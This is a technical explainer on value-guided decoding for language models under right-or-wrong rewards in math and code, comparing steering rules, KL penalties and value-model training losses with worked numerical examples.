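# Value-guided decoding with verifiable rewards: do methods built for reward-model scores work for math and code?

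## Guided decoding and the two kinds of reward

Value-guided decoding methods steer a language model's output without changing the model's weights. A second network takes the unfinished answer as input and predicts how well the finished answer will score, and the generation procedure favours continuations with higher predicted scores. Researchers built most of these methods for tasks such as summarising a forum post or replying helpfully in a chat, where another trained network supplies the score. In mathematics and programming, the score more often comes from a program that marks the answer right or wrong.

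Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on such right-or-wrong signals, has brought strong gains in mathematics and programming, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Guided-RLVR* (2026). But RLVR changes the model's own weights, and the same signals may not work as well for guiding a frozen model.

### One problem, token by token

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a short run of digits. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the generation program draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. An example problem is "A box holds 6 eggs. Tom buys 4 boxes and breaks 5 eggs. How many whole eggs does he have?" The right answer is 19.

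The *reference policy* is the unmodified model whose output we want to steer. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that picks the next action, which here is the next token. The *prefix* is the prompt plus the part of the answer written so far. Suppose the prefix ends in "Tom starts with", and the reference policy gives "24" a probability of 0.6 and "10" (the result of adding when one should multiply) a probability of 0.4.

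A *reward* is a number given to a finished answer. Here it is 1 if the final number is 19, and 0 otherwise. An unfinished answer earns nothing. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines the reward as zero at every token except the one that ends the text. So the model chooses between "24" and "10" early in the answer, but the reward comes only at the end.

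A *rollout* is a completion that the reference policy writes from a given prefix to the end of the answer. If 90 of 100 rollouts from the prefix ending in "24" arrive at 19, and only 5 of 100 from the prefix ending in "10" do, then the *success probability* p is roughly 0.9 for the first prefix and 0.05 for the second. Before the choice between them, p was 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. Running a hundred rollouts for every candidate token would take far more compute than answering the question many times over. Instead, one trains a network, called the *value model*, on a large stock of stored rollouts to predict the average reward from the prefix alone. Its output is an estimate of p when rewards are 0 or 1, and an expected score when they are graded.

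*Guided decoding* is generation in which a second model's scores change which tokens, or longer blocks of tokens, end up in the answer. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, use the term slightly more broadly and also allow hand-written rules as the scoring function. A simple version multiplies each token's probability by its estimated p and rescales the results to sum to one. "24" then gets 0.54 before rescaling and 0.96 after, and "10" gets 0.02 before and 0.04 after. If the reference policy writes everything after that one choice, the chance of ending at 19 rises from 0.56 to 0.87.

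### The price of departing from the reference policy

One could push harder and forbid "10" altogether. Most of the methods here rest on an objective that discourages pushing without limit: raise the expected reward, but pay for every unit of distance from the reference policy. The unit comes from the KL divergence, which is the average, over answers drawn from the steered model, of the logarithm of the steered probability divided by the reference probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In one formula:

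J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − η · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y an answer drawn from the steered policy π, r the reward, π₀ the reference policy, and η (eta) the penalty per nat. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) treats an objective of this kind as canonical for steering at generation time. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also writes the penalty as η, while Mudgal and colleagues instead multiply the reward by a coefficient equivalent to 1/η.

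In the egg problem, shifting the probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.96 and 0.04 raises the success probability by 0.31, with a KL divergence of about 0.37 nats. The penalty is η times this divergence. At η = 0.5 the penalty is 0.19, which is less than the gain, so the shift is worthwhile. At η = 1 the penalty exceeds the gain, and a milder shift would do better. A smaller η therefore means stronger steering.

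The penalty for drifting from the reference policy has two justifications. A model that drifts far may lose abilities that the reward does not measure, and it may find answers that score well only because the reward is faulty. Mudgal and colleagues kept their comparisons below 10 nats because steered models show marked signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that point.

### The early methods and what they were for

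*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021), the oldest method considered here, trains a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text will have some yes-or-no attribute, and multiplies the token probabilities by that prediction, as in the egg example. Yang and Klein tested it on completing couplets, keeping text on a topic, and making translations more formal.

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses no value model. It takes the most probable next tokens, runs a reward model on the prefix with each candidate appended, and adds the weighted reward to the language model's score for that token. The paper tests this mainly on HH-RLHF, a collection of assistant dialogues in which crowd workers picked the more helpful and harmless of two replies, and also on a second preference dataset from Stanford.

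In Controlled Decoding, Mudgal and colleagues trained a value model, which they called a "prefix scorer". It can reweight single tokens or pick the best of several sampled blocks. They tested it on longer chat replies, helpful and harmless dialogue, and summaries of Reddit posts. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) introduced a similar method, Value Augmented Sampling, in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*. It reweights only the most probable tokens and was first tested on summaries and dialogue. It needs the reference policy's token probabilities but not its weights, so it can steer a model that is available only through a company's API.

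PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for training language models, also produces a value model, which developers usually discard. Liu, Cohen and colleagues kept it and used it to steer the PPO-trained model through a tree search that explores continuations a few tokens deep before choosing each token. They tried the method on changing the sentiment of a text, reducing toxicity, writing background facts that help a question-answering system, and chat.

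These methods did fairly well on the tasks they were built for. Han and colleagues roughly matched best-of-128 (sampling 128 complete answers and returning the one with the highest score) with at most a sixth of the computation. Mudgal and colleagues got replies as long from six candidates per block as from fifty complete answers, but their method fell short of best-of-N on dialogue quality and summaries. Khanov and colleagues reported a 19.56% rise in average reward, but they measured it with the same reward model they used to guide decoding. In their more independent comparison, GPT-4 preferred the guided reply or called a tie in 64% of cases.

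Two of these papers already contain a 0/1 reward. In the couplet task, a rule-based program checks that the second line has the right metre, rhymes with the first and ends a sentence. GPT-2 Medium, a small language model of the time, never passed on 154 opening lines from Shakespeare's sonnets. A version fine-tuned for the task passed 21% of the time, and the guided version 44%. The training data, ten million samples from GPT-2, contained essentially no correct couplets. The method probably still worked because Yang and Klein trained a separate predictor for each of the three conditions, and text that meets any single one of them is not so rare. A condition like "the final number is 19" cannot be split into simpler conditions in this way.

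The other case is tool use. Han and colleagues collected GPT-3.5's answers to 8,000 requests for a home-search service, recorded only whether each sequence of calls succeeded, and trained a one-billion-parameter value model on the outcomes. Guidance raised the success rate from 62.8% to 84.5% with a worked example in the prompt, and from 17.4% to 27.9% without one. The experiment compared guidance only with unguided GPT-3.5, so it does not show whether sampling several attempts would have done as well.

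A benchmark with an answer key tests guidance by 0/1 rewards only if those rewards guide the decoding. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) includes ARGS as a baseline on two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro. A reward model's score still guides ARGS there, and the answer key is used only to grade the results.

### A reward model and a checker

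A *reward model* is a trained network that gives a finished answer a continuous score. It is usually trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, labelled to show which one a person preferred. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, using a loss that applies a logistic function to the difference between them. Because only the difference matters, adding 5 to both scores changes nothing. A score of 2.3 therefore means little by itself, and the right steering strength has to be found by trial. Khanov and colleagues settled on a weight of 1.5 for one family of language models and 2 for another.

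A *checker* is a program that marks a finished answer right (1) or wrong (0), and this score is a *verifiable reward*. For the egg problem, the checker extracts the last number in the answer and compares it with 19. Because the scale is fixed, η is simply the gain in success probability required for each nat.

A model might produce three finished answers to the problem. The first works through the multiplication and subtraction and ends at 19, the second is just the number 19, and the third is friendly and well laid out but ends at 18. A reward model might score them 3.1, 0.8 and 2.6. The checker scores them 1, 1 and 0 because it tests only whether the final number is correct, so the first answer gets no extra credit for its working and the third gets none for being close.

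Graded rewards are often learned, but they don't have to be. The reply-length reward in Controlled Decoding is graded, but a program computes it as the logarithm of the token count over 1,024. Formality, in Yang and Klein's translation task, is binary, but no simple rule can decide it. Mathematical correctness is unusual because it is binary and a program can check it.

A learned reward model makes errors, and optimisation can exploit them. The reward model behind ARGS agreed with the human choice on about 75% of held-out pairs. Han and colleagues saw this problem when they trained a model with PPO to write concise summaries. It got a higher reward than their guided model, but GPT-4 judged its summaries worse. A checker for whole-number answers leaves much less room for such exploitation. However, the value model is a learned network with either kind of reward, so even with a perfect checker,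 guided decoding can favour outputs that the value model overrates.

A reward model has the advantage of returning a number for any text. A checker needs something to check against, such as an answer key, a set of tests or a formal statement of the theorem, and a prompt like "write a good summary" provides none. The difference is largest on unfinished text. ARGS scores prefixes with a reward model trained on complete replies, which is questionable but at least gives different tokens different scores. If an answer comparison replaced the reward model, "Tom starts with 24" and "Tom starts with 10" would both get 0, because neither has reached a final answer. A separate value model, which is optional with a reward model, is therefore necessary with this kind of checker.

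In Zhou and colleagues' formulation, the same equations apply whether the final reward is the correctness of a solution in mathematics or a learned preference score in chat. Any obstacle to transfer therefore lies in what a method can learn from the reward and when the reward is available.

### When the checker can run

For most mathematics, the checker is available only in training. Training problems come with answer keys, so a program can compare each rollout's answer with the correct one and store a 1 or a 0. When a user enters a new problem, nobody has the key. Decoding then relies on what the value model learned from the checker, and no later test catches the value model's mistakes. Benchmark problems also have answer keys, which experimenters may use to grade final answers, but a method that consulted the key during generation would be solving a different and much easier problem.

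Programming often falls in between. A task may come with a few visible tests, while a larger hidden set decides the reward. The generation procedure can run each candidate program on the visible tests and discard the failures, but a program that passes can still fail the hidden tests. For example, if the egg problem is written as a function of three inputs and the only visible test uses 4, 6 and 5, a program that always returns 19 will pass that test.

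A proof checker such as Lean can run in full at generation time, accepting or rejecting a finished proof of a new formal statement just as it did in training. The procedure can then keep sampling until a proof passes, which takes fewer than two attempts on average at a success probability of 0.56 and a thousand at 0.001. Guidance mostly makes this search faster, since the checker already verifies the result. The couplet task also belongs in this group because its rules could have filtered the finished lines, but Yang and Klein used them to evaluate the output and left such filtering largely untested.

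*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction in theory, between reward functions that are known during generation and those that are not. It treats 0/1 rewards as a special case of its general problem. When the reward function is known, the method replaces the value model's estimate for the finished answer with the true reward; otherwise it keeps the estimate.

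### Four things that have to carry over

Whether methods built for reward-model scores work for mathematics and code is really a separate question for each part of the method.

The target is the distribution over answers that the steering is meant to produce. Zhou and colleagues object that Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling guide decoding with the plain expected reward, which in general does not maximise the objective above. The exact weights come from the *soft value*, which is the value of a prefix when departures from the reference policy are penalised. Is the objection as serious when the reward can take only two values?

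Values can also be harder to learn from verifiable rewards. A graded score separates a poor reply from a slightly better one, but if every rollout on a hard problem fails, the 0/1 labels are identical and can't show which prefix was more promising. The value model's accuracy matters for guided decoding. When Han and colleagues tripled the training data for a value model, its validation error fell from 0.852 to 0.676 and the average reward of the guided answers rose from 0.287 to 0.411.

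Steering may also transfer badly to math and code because the outputs can be much longer. Khanov and colleagues capped their chat replies at 128 tokens, while a worked solution can run to thousands, and one wrong digit can spoil it. Rohatgi and colleagues show that seemingly harmless errors in a learned guide can build up over a long generation until standard methods fail badly.

Finally, guidance leads the model to prefixes that the reference policy seldom reaches, so a value model trained only on the reference policy's answers may be least reliable where it is most needed. The natural remedy is to collect new answers under guidance and retrain the value model, in repeated rounds. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) does this with a method called Iterative Value Refinement, using reward-model scores on summaries, dialogue and instruction following, not mathematics or code.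 With a checker, a further round might produce the first correct answers to problems that the reference policy almost never solves, or it might only add more copies of correct answers that the policy already produces.

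## What the target distribution becomes when the reward is 0 or 1

Zhou and colleagues' objection to steering by expected reward is more serious for some kinds of reward than for others. With a 0/1 reward, the expected reward and the soft value are both simple enough to compare by hand.

### The exact steering weight

It is easiest to start with whole answers to a single prompt. The distribution that maximises E[r] − η · KL gives each answer y a probability proportional to

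π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/η)

Each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves this by rewriting the objective. Call the distribution above π*, and let Z be the average of exp(r/η) over rollouts of the reference policy. Then for any policy π,

J(π) = η · ln Z − η · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and lowers the total otherwise, so π* is the only maximiser and its score is η · ln Z.

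The same argument works from any prefix s if "answers" now means completions of s. The best achievable score from s, after paying for all further divergence, is the soft value:

V(s) = η · ln E[exp(r/η) | s]

V(s) is the score of the best steered policy, but the average is over rollouts of the unmodified reference policy, so estimating V(s) doesn't require running the steered policy.

A generation procedure needs probabilities for the next token. To get them, add up π* over all answers that begin with s followed by token a. The result is

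π*(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · E[exp(r/η) | s, a]

The last factor is the exact steering weight of token a. Applied at every step, it produces whole answers distributed exactly as π*.

Zhou and colleagues reach the same formulas through the soft Bellman equations, which compute values backwards from the end of the text. In general, these equations include an average, outside the logarithm, over the outcomes of each action. Appending a token has only one outcome, so the average disappears and the recursion reduces to a single expectation, a result they credit to earlier work. This simplification fails when outcomes are random, such as when the model queries a search service that may return different results each time.

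In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) treat steering as sampling from the reference policy multiplied by a function of the finished text. They show that the ideal weight for a prefix is the average of that function over the reference policy's completions. When the function is exp(r/η), the ideal weight is the one above.

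### Putting in a 0/1 reward

From a prefix with success probability p, exp(r/η) equals e^(1/η) with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p. The steering weight is therefore

1 + p · (e^(1/η) − 1)

and p is the only unknown in it. A value model that predicts p accurately gives the exact weight for any η, so a user can change the steering strength without retraining. For a prompt, *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) suggests estimating the soft value by sampling several answers from the reference policy and averaging. With a 0/1 reward, that amounts to counting how many are right.

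A graded score requires more information. Suppose the scores of rollouts from a prefix follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The soft value is then

μ + σ²/(2η)

so the spread of the scores counts as well as their average. Take η = 0.1 and two continuations, one with scores averaging 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the other with scores averaging 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Their soft values are 0.55 and 0.85. The second continuation is better despite its lower average because later steering can pick out its high-scoring completions. A value model that predicts only the average would rank the two the wrong way round.

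With a 0/1 reward, the probability of success, p, determines the whole distribution, including its variance, p(1 − p). Zhou and colleagues train their value model to predict the full distribution of rewards, which is easier for right-or-wrong tasks because the model only has to predict p.

The formula changes if the user plans to draw several answers and needs only one to be right. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the optimal policy when the reward is the chance that at least one of k independent answers succeeds. For k = 1, its normalising constant is the expression above, evaluated at the prompt. For larger k, the exponent 1/η becomes k(1 − q)^(k−1)/η, where q is the steered policy's own success probability. With k = 4 and q = 0.5, the exponent is half as large as for a single answer, because one of the four attempts will probably succeed already and raising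 q further adds little to the reward.

### Higher odds, at a price

The effect of the target on accuracy follows from a way of splitting the KL divergence. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates it into three parts: the change in the total probability of a right answer, the change in relative probabilities among right answers, and the change in relative probabilities among wrong ones. That paper takes the divergence in the opposite direction, but the split has the same form here. With a 0/1 reward, only the first change earns anything. The best policy therefore leaves the proportions within each group alone, and the whole problem reduces to choosing one number, the new success probability q. Setting the derivative of q − η · KL to zero gives

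q/(1 − q) = e^(1/η) · p/(1 − p)

Optimal steering multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/η), whatever they were at the start.

In the egg problem, p is 0.56 before the first choice, so the odds of success are 1.27 to 1. At η = 0.5 the multiplier is 7.4, which raises the odds to 9.4 to 1 and the success probability to 0.90, with a KL divergence of 0.29 nats. The earlier example reweighted only the first number and reached 0.87 with a divergence of 0.37 nats, so steering the later tokens as well gives a higher success probability with less divergence.

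At η = 0.1, the value Zhou and colleagues use for most of their mathematics experiments, the multiplier is about 22,000. A problem that the reference policy solves once in a thousand attempts would then be solved 96% of the time, and one that it solves once in a million attempts about 2% of the time. The measured gains, given in a later section, are far smaller. The formula specifies the target but assumes the exact p of every prefix, and knowing that for a hard problem is close to knowing the solution. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that computing true values is typically intractable, so the difficulty remains in estimating p.

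For any η above zero, q stays below 1 if p does. The paper on plasticity-preserving regularization proves that such a gap below 1 remains for either direction of the KL divergence. As η goes to 0, the probability of every wrong answer goes to 0, and the probability of each right answer y goes to π₀(y)/p. This limit is the reference policy conditioned on the answer being right, which Dymetman calls the filtered model.

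In the limit of strong steering, the target distribution for single tokens comes from multiplying each reference probability by p and rescaling. FUDGE uses the same rule, which Yang and Klein derived from Bayes' theorem, so its weights are already exact for a checker in this limit. Zhou and colleagues remark that FUDGE does not solve the KL-penalised problem, which is true at any fixed η, but with 0/1 rewards the two solutions converge as η goes to 0.

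The filtered model has a simple price. Each right answer becomes 1/p times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is

ln(1/p)

This is 0.58 nats for the egg problem, 6.9 nats when p is one in a thousand and 13.8 nats when it is one in a million. Mudgal and colleagues' ceiling of 10 nats corresponds to a p of about one in 22,000. When p is 0, the value is infinite and every continuation has a steering weight of exactly 1, so the target is the reference policy. Guidance can make rare right answers common, but it cannot produce an answer that has zero probability under the reference policy. Language models seldom give any text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the problem is a p too small to estimate.

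The same 1/p appears in Zhou and colleagues' bound on how far their method can fall short of the best policy. For general rewards, the bound can grow exponentially in 1/η, but for 0/1 rewards they replace the exponential terms with terms in 1/p. Strong steering then does not by itself weaken the guarantee, provided that the reference policy has a reasonable chance of success.

Sampling whole answers until a checker accepts one also draws from the filtered model and needs no value model, but it takes 1/p attempts on average. Suppose an answer has 20 yes-or-no choices, all of which must be right, and the reference policy has a 50% chance of getting each one right. Sampling whole answers would take about a million attempts. With exact values, the procedure can reject a wrong choice as soon as it appears, which takes about two candidates per choice. Rohatgi and colleagues prove in general that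 exact values can exponentially reduce the computation needed for sampling.

### The older rule on the same problem

Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling multiply token probabilities by exp(p/η) instead of 1 + p(e^(1/η) − 1). In Controlled Decoding, Mudgal and colleagues define an objective that penalizes divergence only on the next token and assumes that the reference policy writes everything after it. A token's value is then exactly p, and exp(p/η) is optimal. They acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than one over whole answers. In Value Augmented Sampling, Han and colleagues present the same rule as the solution to the whole-answer problem, but in general it isn't.

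The older rule is also right for whole answers if every candidate token leads to Gaussian scores with the same variance, because the term σ²/(2η) is then identical for all of them and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. A reward model's scores might come close to meeting this condition, but right-or-wrong outcomes can't unless the candidates' values of p happen to match, because their variance changes with p.

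The table compares the rules on two continuations that are equally likely under the reference policy. Each entry is the probability that a rule assigns to the better continuation.

| η | p = 0.02 and 0.10: exact | p = 0.02 and 0.10: older rule | p = 0.5 and 0.9: exact | p = 0.5 and 0.9: older rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 52% | 58% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 69% | 64% | 98% |
| 0.02 | 83% | 98% | 64% | over 99.9% |

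When steering is weak, the rules give nearly the same results. But at η = 0.1, the older rule favors the better of the two poor continuations too little and the better of the two good ones much too strongly.

The soft values at η = 0.1 explain why. They are 0.61 and 0.77 for the poor pair, and 0.93 and 0.99 for the good pair. A prefix with p = 0.02 has a soft value as high as 0.61 because later steering can make success almost certain with about 3.9 nats of divergence, a penalty of 0.39. The older rule ignores this later steering, so it treats the poor pair as 0.08 apart instead of 0.16, and the good pair as 0.4 apart instead of 0.06.

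When p is well above e^(−1/η), a small increase in p raises the logarithm of the exact weight by about 1/p times that increase. For the older rule the factor is always 1/η, so the changeover comes where p is close to η. The exact rule therefore depends on the ratio of two success probabilities, while the older rule depends on their difference. On a hard problem, raising p from 0.02 to 0.10 makes success five times as likely, and a rule for mathematics should treat that as a large improvement.

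Retuning η does not solve the problem. At η = 0.02 the older rule favors the better option in the poor pair too strongly, and it is almost deterministic on the good pair. One solution may pass through prefixes of both kinds, since p usually starts low on a hard problem and approaches 1 as a correct argument nears its end. The exact rule hardly changes between η = 0.1 and η = 0.02 because at η = 0.1 it is already close to the filtered model, where the weights are proportional to p.

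Small differences in success probability also add up under the older rule. Suppose two wordings of the same correct step have success probabilities of 0.90 and 0.92. The exact rule makes the second about 2% more likely relative to the first. The older rule makes it 22% more likely at η = 0.1 and more than seven times as likely at η = 0.01. Over hundreds of tokens, the older rule's preferences move the text far from the reference policy without making the answer much more likely to be right. This fits the higher KL divergence that Zhou and colleagues measured for that rule.

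### A counterexample that needs a graded reward

Zhou and colleagues also prove that the older rule can fail. In their example, the first token leads either left or right. Going left always earns a reward of 0.1. After going right, the reference policy earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is only 0.05. The older rule therefore goes left more often as η shrinks, and its reward approaches 0.1. The exact rule compares exp(0.1/η) with 0.05 · exp(1/η) + 0.95. If the reference policy is equally likely to go left or right, the exact rule favours the right for any η below about 0.73. At η = 0.1 it goes right more than 99% of the time, and further steering then leads to the reward of 1.

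The example's claim about divergence is weaker. P_L and P_R are the reference policy's probabilities of going left and right. As η goes to 0, the theorem gives a divergence of ln(1/P_L) for the older rule and ln(1/P_R) for the exact rule. The second figure covers only the first token, and taking the 5% branch adds another ln 20, or about 3 nats. The exact policy therefore has the lower total divergence only if P_L is less than a twentieth of P_R. This does not affect the claim about reward.

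The failure depends on the guaranteed reward of 0.1, which a checker that returns only 0 or 1 cannot produce. With such a checker, an expected reward of 0.1 means that one rollout in ten is correct. Going left would then be the better choice, and later tokens could lead to one of those correct answers. More generally, 1 + p(e^(1/η) − 1) and exp(p/η) both increase with p, so with 0/1 rewards the two rules always rank continuations in the same order and differ only in how strongly they favour the best one.

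For code, the counterexample does not apply if the reward is 1 only when a program passes every test. If the reward is the share of tests passed, a program that reliably passes a tenth of them corresponds to the guaranteed 0.1, and steering by expected reward can select it.

### Always taking the highest success probability

The simplest way to use exact values is to take, at each step, the token with the highest p among those that the reference policy could write. With a 0/1 reward this always ends in a right answer if p is above 0 at the start and the answer has a maximum length. The proof takes two lines:

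1. The p of a prefix is the average of the p of its continuations, weighted by their reference probabilities, so the best continuation has a p at least as high as the prefix.
2. Along the chosen path p therefore never falls, and since a finished answer has p equal to 0 or 1 and the path started above 0, it must end at 1.

As η goes to 0, the older rule becomes this procedure, apart from ties, and matches the exact rule's accuracy.

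Graded rewards offer no such guarantee. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example with strings of random bits. When the strings have 20 bits, a first bit of 1 guarantees a reward of about 0.002. A first bit of 0 leads to a reward of 1 if the last ten bits are all 0 and to no reward otherwise, so its expected reward is about 0.001. Taking the higher expected reward at each step therefore yields only 0.002. Beam search, which keeps several of the best prefixes at once, yields the same unless it keeps more than 512. Sampling in proportion to reference probability times reward yields at least a third on average. In a second example, taking the highest soft value also falls short, yielding 0.5 while sampling from the exact target yields about 0.67. Both examples, like Zhou and colleagues' counterexample, rely on a modest reward that is certain.

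With a checker, the procedure loses variety and closeness to the reference policy. It always returns the same answer, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is the negative logarithm of that answer's reference probability. If a solution has 200 tokens and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.8, the divergence is about 45 nats. The filtered model for the egg problem is right just as often and has a divergence of 0.58 nats.

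Dymetman stresses that every distribution containing only right answers has an expected reward of exactly 1, whether it covers all of them or repeats a single one. Among these distributions, the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy, and the KL penalty is the only reason to prefer it. In his toy example, three of five possible answers are right, with reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. The filtered model gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, for a divergence of 0.69 nats. Always returning the first right answer gives the same expected reward, but with a divergence of 2.30 nats.

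The lost variety may not matter to a user who wants one correct number. It matters more once the values are only estimates, because a procedure that always returns the same answer gains nothing from a second attempt. It also matters in training, where the policy usually can't match the filtered model exactly and the choice is among approximations. Dymetman compares a policy that is right 93% of the time and nearly keeps the reference proportions with one that is right 98% of the time but puts 0.88 of its probability on a single answer. By his formula, the second policy scores higher once η falls below about 0.06. He argues that this effect helps explain why models trained on verifiable rewards often get better at single attempts while covering fewer problems over many attempts.

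*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher, Dymetman and colleagues, 2025) makes the filtered model the explicit target of training. It uses a family of divergences to trade precision against diversity. On a Lean theorem-proving benchmark, the method solved more of the problems over repeated attempts than any earlier method in the comparison.

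## Learning success probabilities from right-or-wrong outcomes

When the reward is 0 or 1, exact steering depends on one unknown, the success probability p of each prefix. The value model has to learn p from finished answers that a checker has marked right or wrong, and each mark gives very little information about the prefixes of that answer.

### From rollouts to labels

The basic procedure needs no human labelling:

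1. Take a training problem with a known answer and choose a prefix, which may be the bare prompt or the prompt plus part of a solution.
2. Let the reference policy complete the prefix to the end.
3. Run the checker on the final answer and store a 1 or a 0.
4. Attach that result to every token of the completion, so that each longer prefix along the way becomes a training example with the same label.
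5. Train a network to predict the label from the prefix.

In their first round, Zhou and colleagues sample 16 solutions per problem, starting from the bare prompt. Their value model is a one-billion-parameter language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

In the egg problem, one rollout might be "Tom starts with 24 eggs. He breaks 5. He has 19." The checker returns 1, so every prefix of this rollout, including "Tom starts with 24", gets the label 1. Another rollout begins the same way but contains a subtraction error and ends at 18, so the same prefix also appears with the label 0. Neither label equals the prefix's true value of 0.9, but a network trained on nine 1s for every 0 after this prefix has the lowest loss when it predicts 0.9.

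The fourth step works because a language model writes one token at a time. If a rollout is cut at any point, the remainder is itself a rollout from the prefix before the cut, so the label is also an unbiased sample of the outcomes from that prefix. This holds only for text that the reference policy wrote. Labels for another model's completions would reflect that model's success rate.

A solution of 500 tokens yields 500 labelled prefixes, but these are far from independent observations because they share one outcome. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the extra prefixes still help by comparing training on all of them with training on only one per solution. Using all prefixes raised the guided model's validation accuracy from 80.5% to 82.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 64.5% to 67.4% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

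### How noisy a single outcome is

A 0/1 label from a prefix with success probability p has variance p(1 − p). At p = 0.1, four rollouts all fail about 66% of the time. The estimate is then 0, the same as for a prefix that can never lead to a right answer.

Small differences are much harder to see. Suppose one continuation has p = 0.10 and another has p = 0.12. For the gap of 0.02 to equal two standard errors, the number of rollouts n from each prefix must satisfy

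(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / n = 0.01²

which gives about 1,960. The gap is worth detecting, because under strong steering the exact rule makes the second continuation 20% more likely relative to the first.

Steering depends on ratios of success probabilities, so the relevant measure of an estimate's accuracy is its relative error. With n rollouts and success probability p, the relative standard error is √((1 − p)/(np)). Reducing it to 10% takes 900 rollouts at p = 0.1, 9,900 at p = 0.01 and 99,900 at p = 0.001. The same quantity, (1 − p)/p, appears in Zhou and colleagues' bound for 0/1 rewards. Hard problems, where successes are rarest, therefore need the most data.

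A reward model can rank two failed answers, while a checker gives both a 0. To estimate how much information is lost, suppose graded scores follow a bell curve and an answer passes if its score exceeds a threshold, which 10% of answers do. If a better prefix shifts the curve so that 12% pass, detecting the shift takes about 700 rollouts per prefix using the average score and 1,960 using the number of passes. If the pass rate instead rises from 1% to 1.2%, the figures are about 1,700 and 21,800. Real reward-model scores track correctness less closely than this, so the comparison overstates their advantage. It still shows why learning from right-or-wrong labels takes so many rollouts when successes are rare.

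Nobody runs thousands of rollouts per prefix. The network generalises across similar prefixes, so it can learn more from one rollout from each of a thousand prefixes than from a thousand rollouts from one. This only helps if the network can recognise which prefixes are similar. When a step's value depends on an unusual feature of one problem, rollouts from other problems do little to improve the estimate.

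### Squared error and cross-entropy

Training also needs a loss, which measures how bad a prediction q is when the label is r. Squared error is (r − q)², and cross-entropy is −ln q when the answer is right and −ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling use squared error. Zhou and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming that rewards follow a bell curve around their average, with the same width for every prefix. The steering rule in both methods needs the same condition, which 0/1 rewards violate.

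Averaged over many labels, both losses are lowest when q equals p. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, they would give the same value model. A real network has to accept some errors, and the two losses price them differently:

| True p | Prediction q | Extra squared error | Extra cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.0063 |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.0282 |

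Squared error penalizes predicting 0.04 for a true value of 0.02 the same as predicting 0.52 for 0.50. But when the predictions are used to steer decoding, the first error doubles a weight and the second changes it by only 4%. Cross-entropy penalizes the first error about eight times as much as the second. It penalizes a prediction that is ten times too low, such as 0.002 for 0.02, much more than either, while squared error penalizes that prediction the least of the three.

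For small errors, the extra cross-entropy is roughly (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), the squared error divided by twice the variance of the label. Cross-entropy therefore underweights hard problems less than squared error does, but it still penalizes the same relative error less when p is small. A 10% relative error adds about a tenth as much loss at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.1, compared with a hundredth as much under squared error.

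The losses also differ in how fast a network learns from an unexpected outcome. The network's output usually passes through a logistic function to keep the prediction between 0 and 1. The correction to the input of that function is then proportional to q − r for cross-entropy and to 2(q − r)q(1 − q) for squared error. If the network predicts 0.001 and the rollout succeeds, the first is about −1 and the second about −0.002. With squared error, the network therefore learns almost nothing from a rare success on a hard problem, which is the most informative label such a problem can produce.

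When Zhou and colleagues replaced squared error with cross-entropy, validation accuracy rose from 81.4% to 82.3% on GSM8K and from 65.4% to 67.4% on MATH. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but the evidence is weak. Each validation set has only about 750 problems, a tenth of the original training set, so the gain on GSM8K is about seven problems. The standard error of a single accuracy figure is about 1.4 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because both versions were tested on the same problems, but the paper gives no error bars for it. Changing the network's output to score one candidate token at a time, instead of the whole vocabulary at once, had a similar effect, adding 0.9 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH.

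The cross-entropy approach can also handle graded rewards by dividing the range of scores into bins and training the network to predict the probability of each bin.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2024) uses a loss that directly targets the ratios between values. The method samples complete solutions independently from the generator, with no extra rollouts from intermediate steps. Training raises the logarithm of the value on prefixes of right solutions and lowers it on prefixes that the current value model favours. Multiplying the values of all equally long prefixes of one problem by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, so training focuses on the relative values that steering needs. Some sampled solutions must still be right, because the part of each update that raises values is computed from them.

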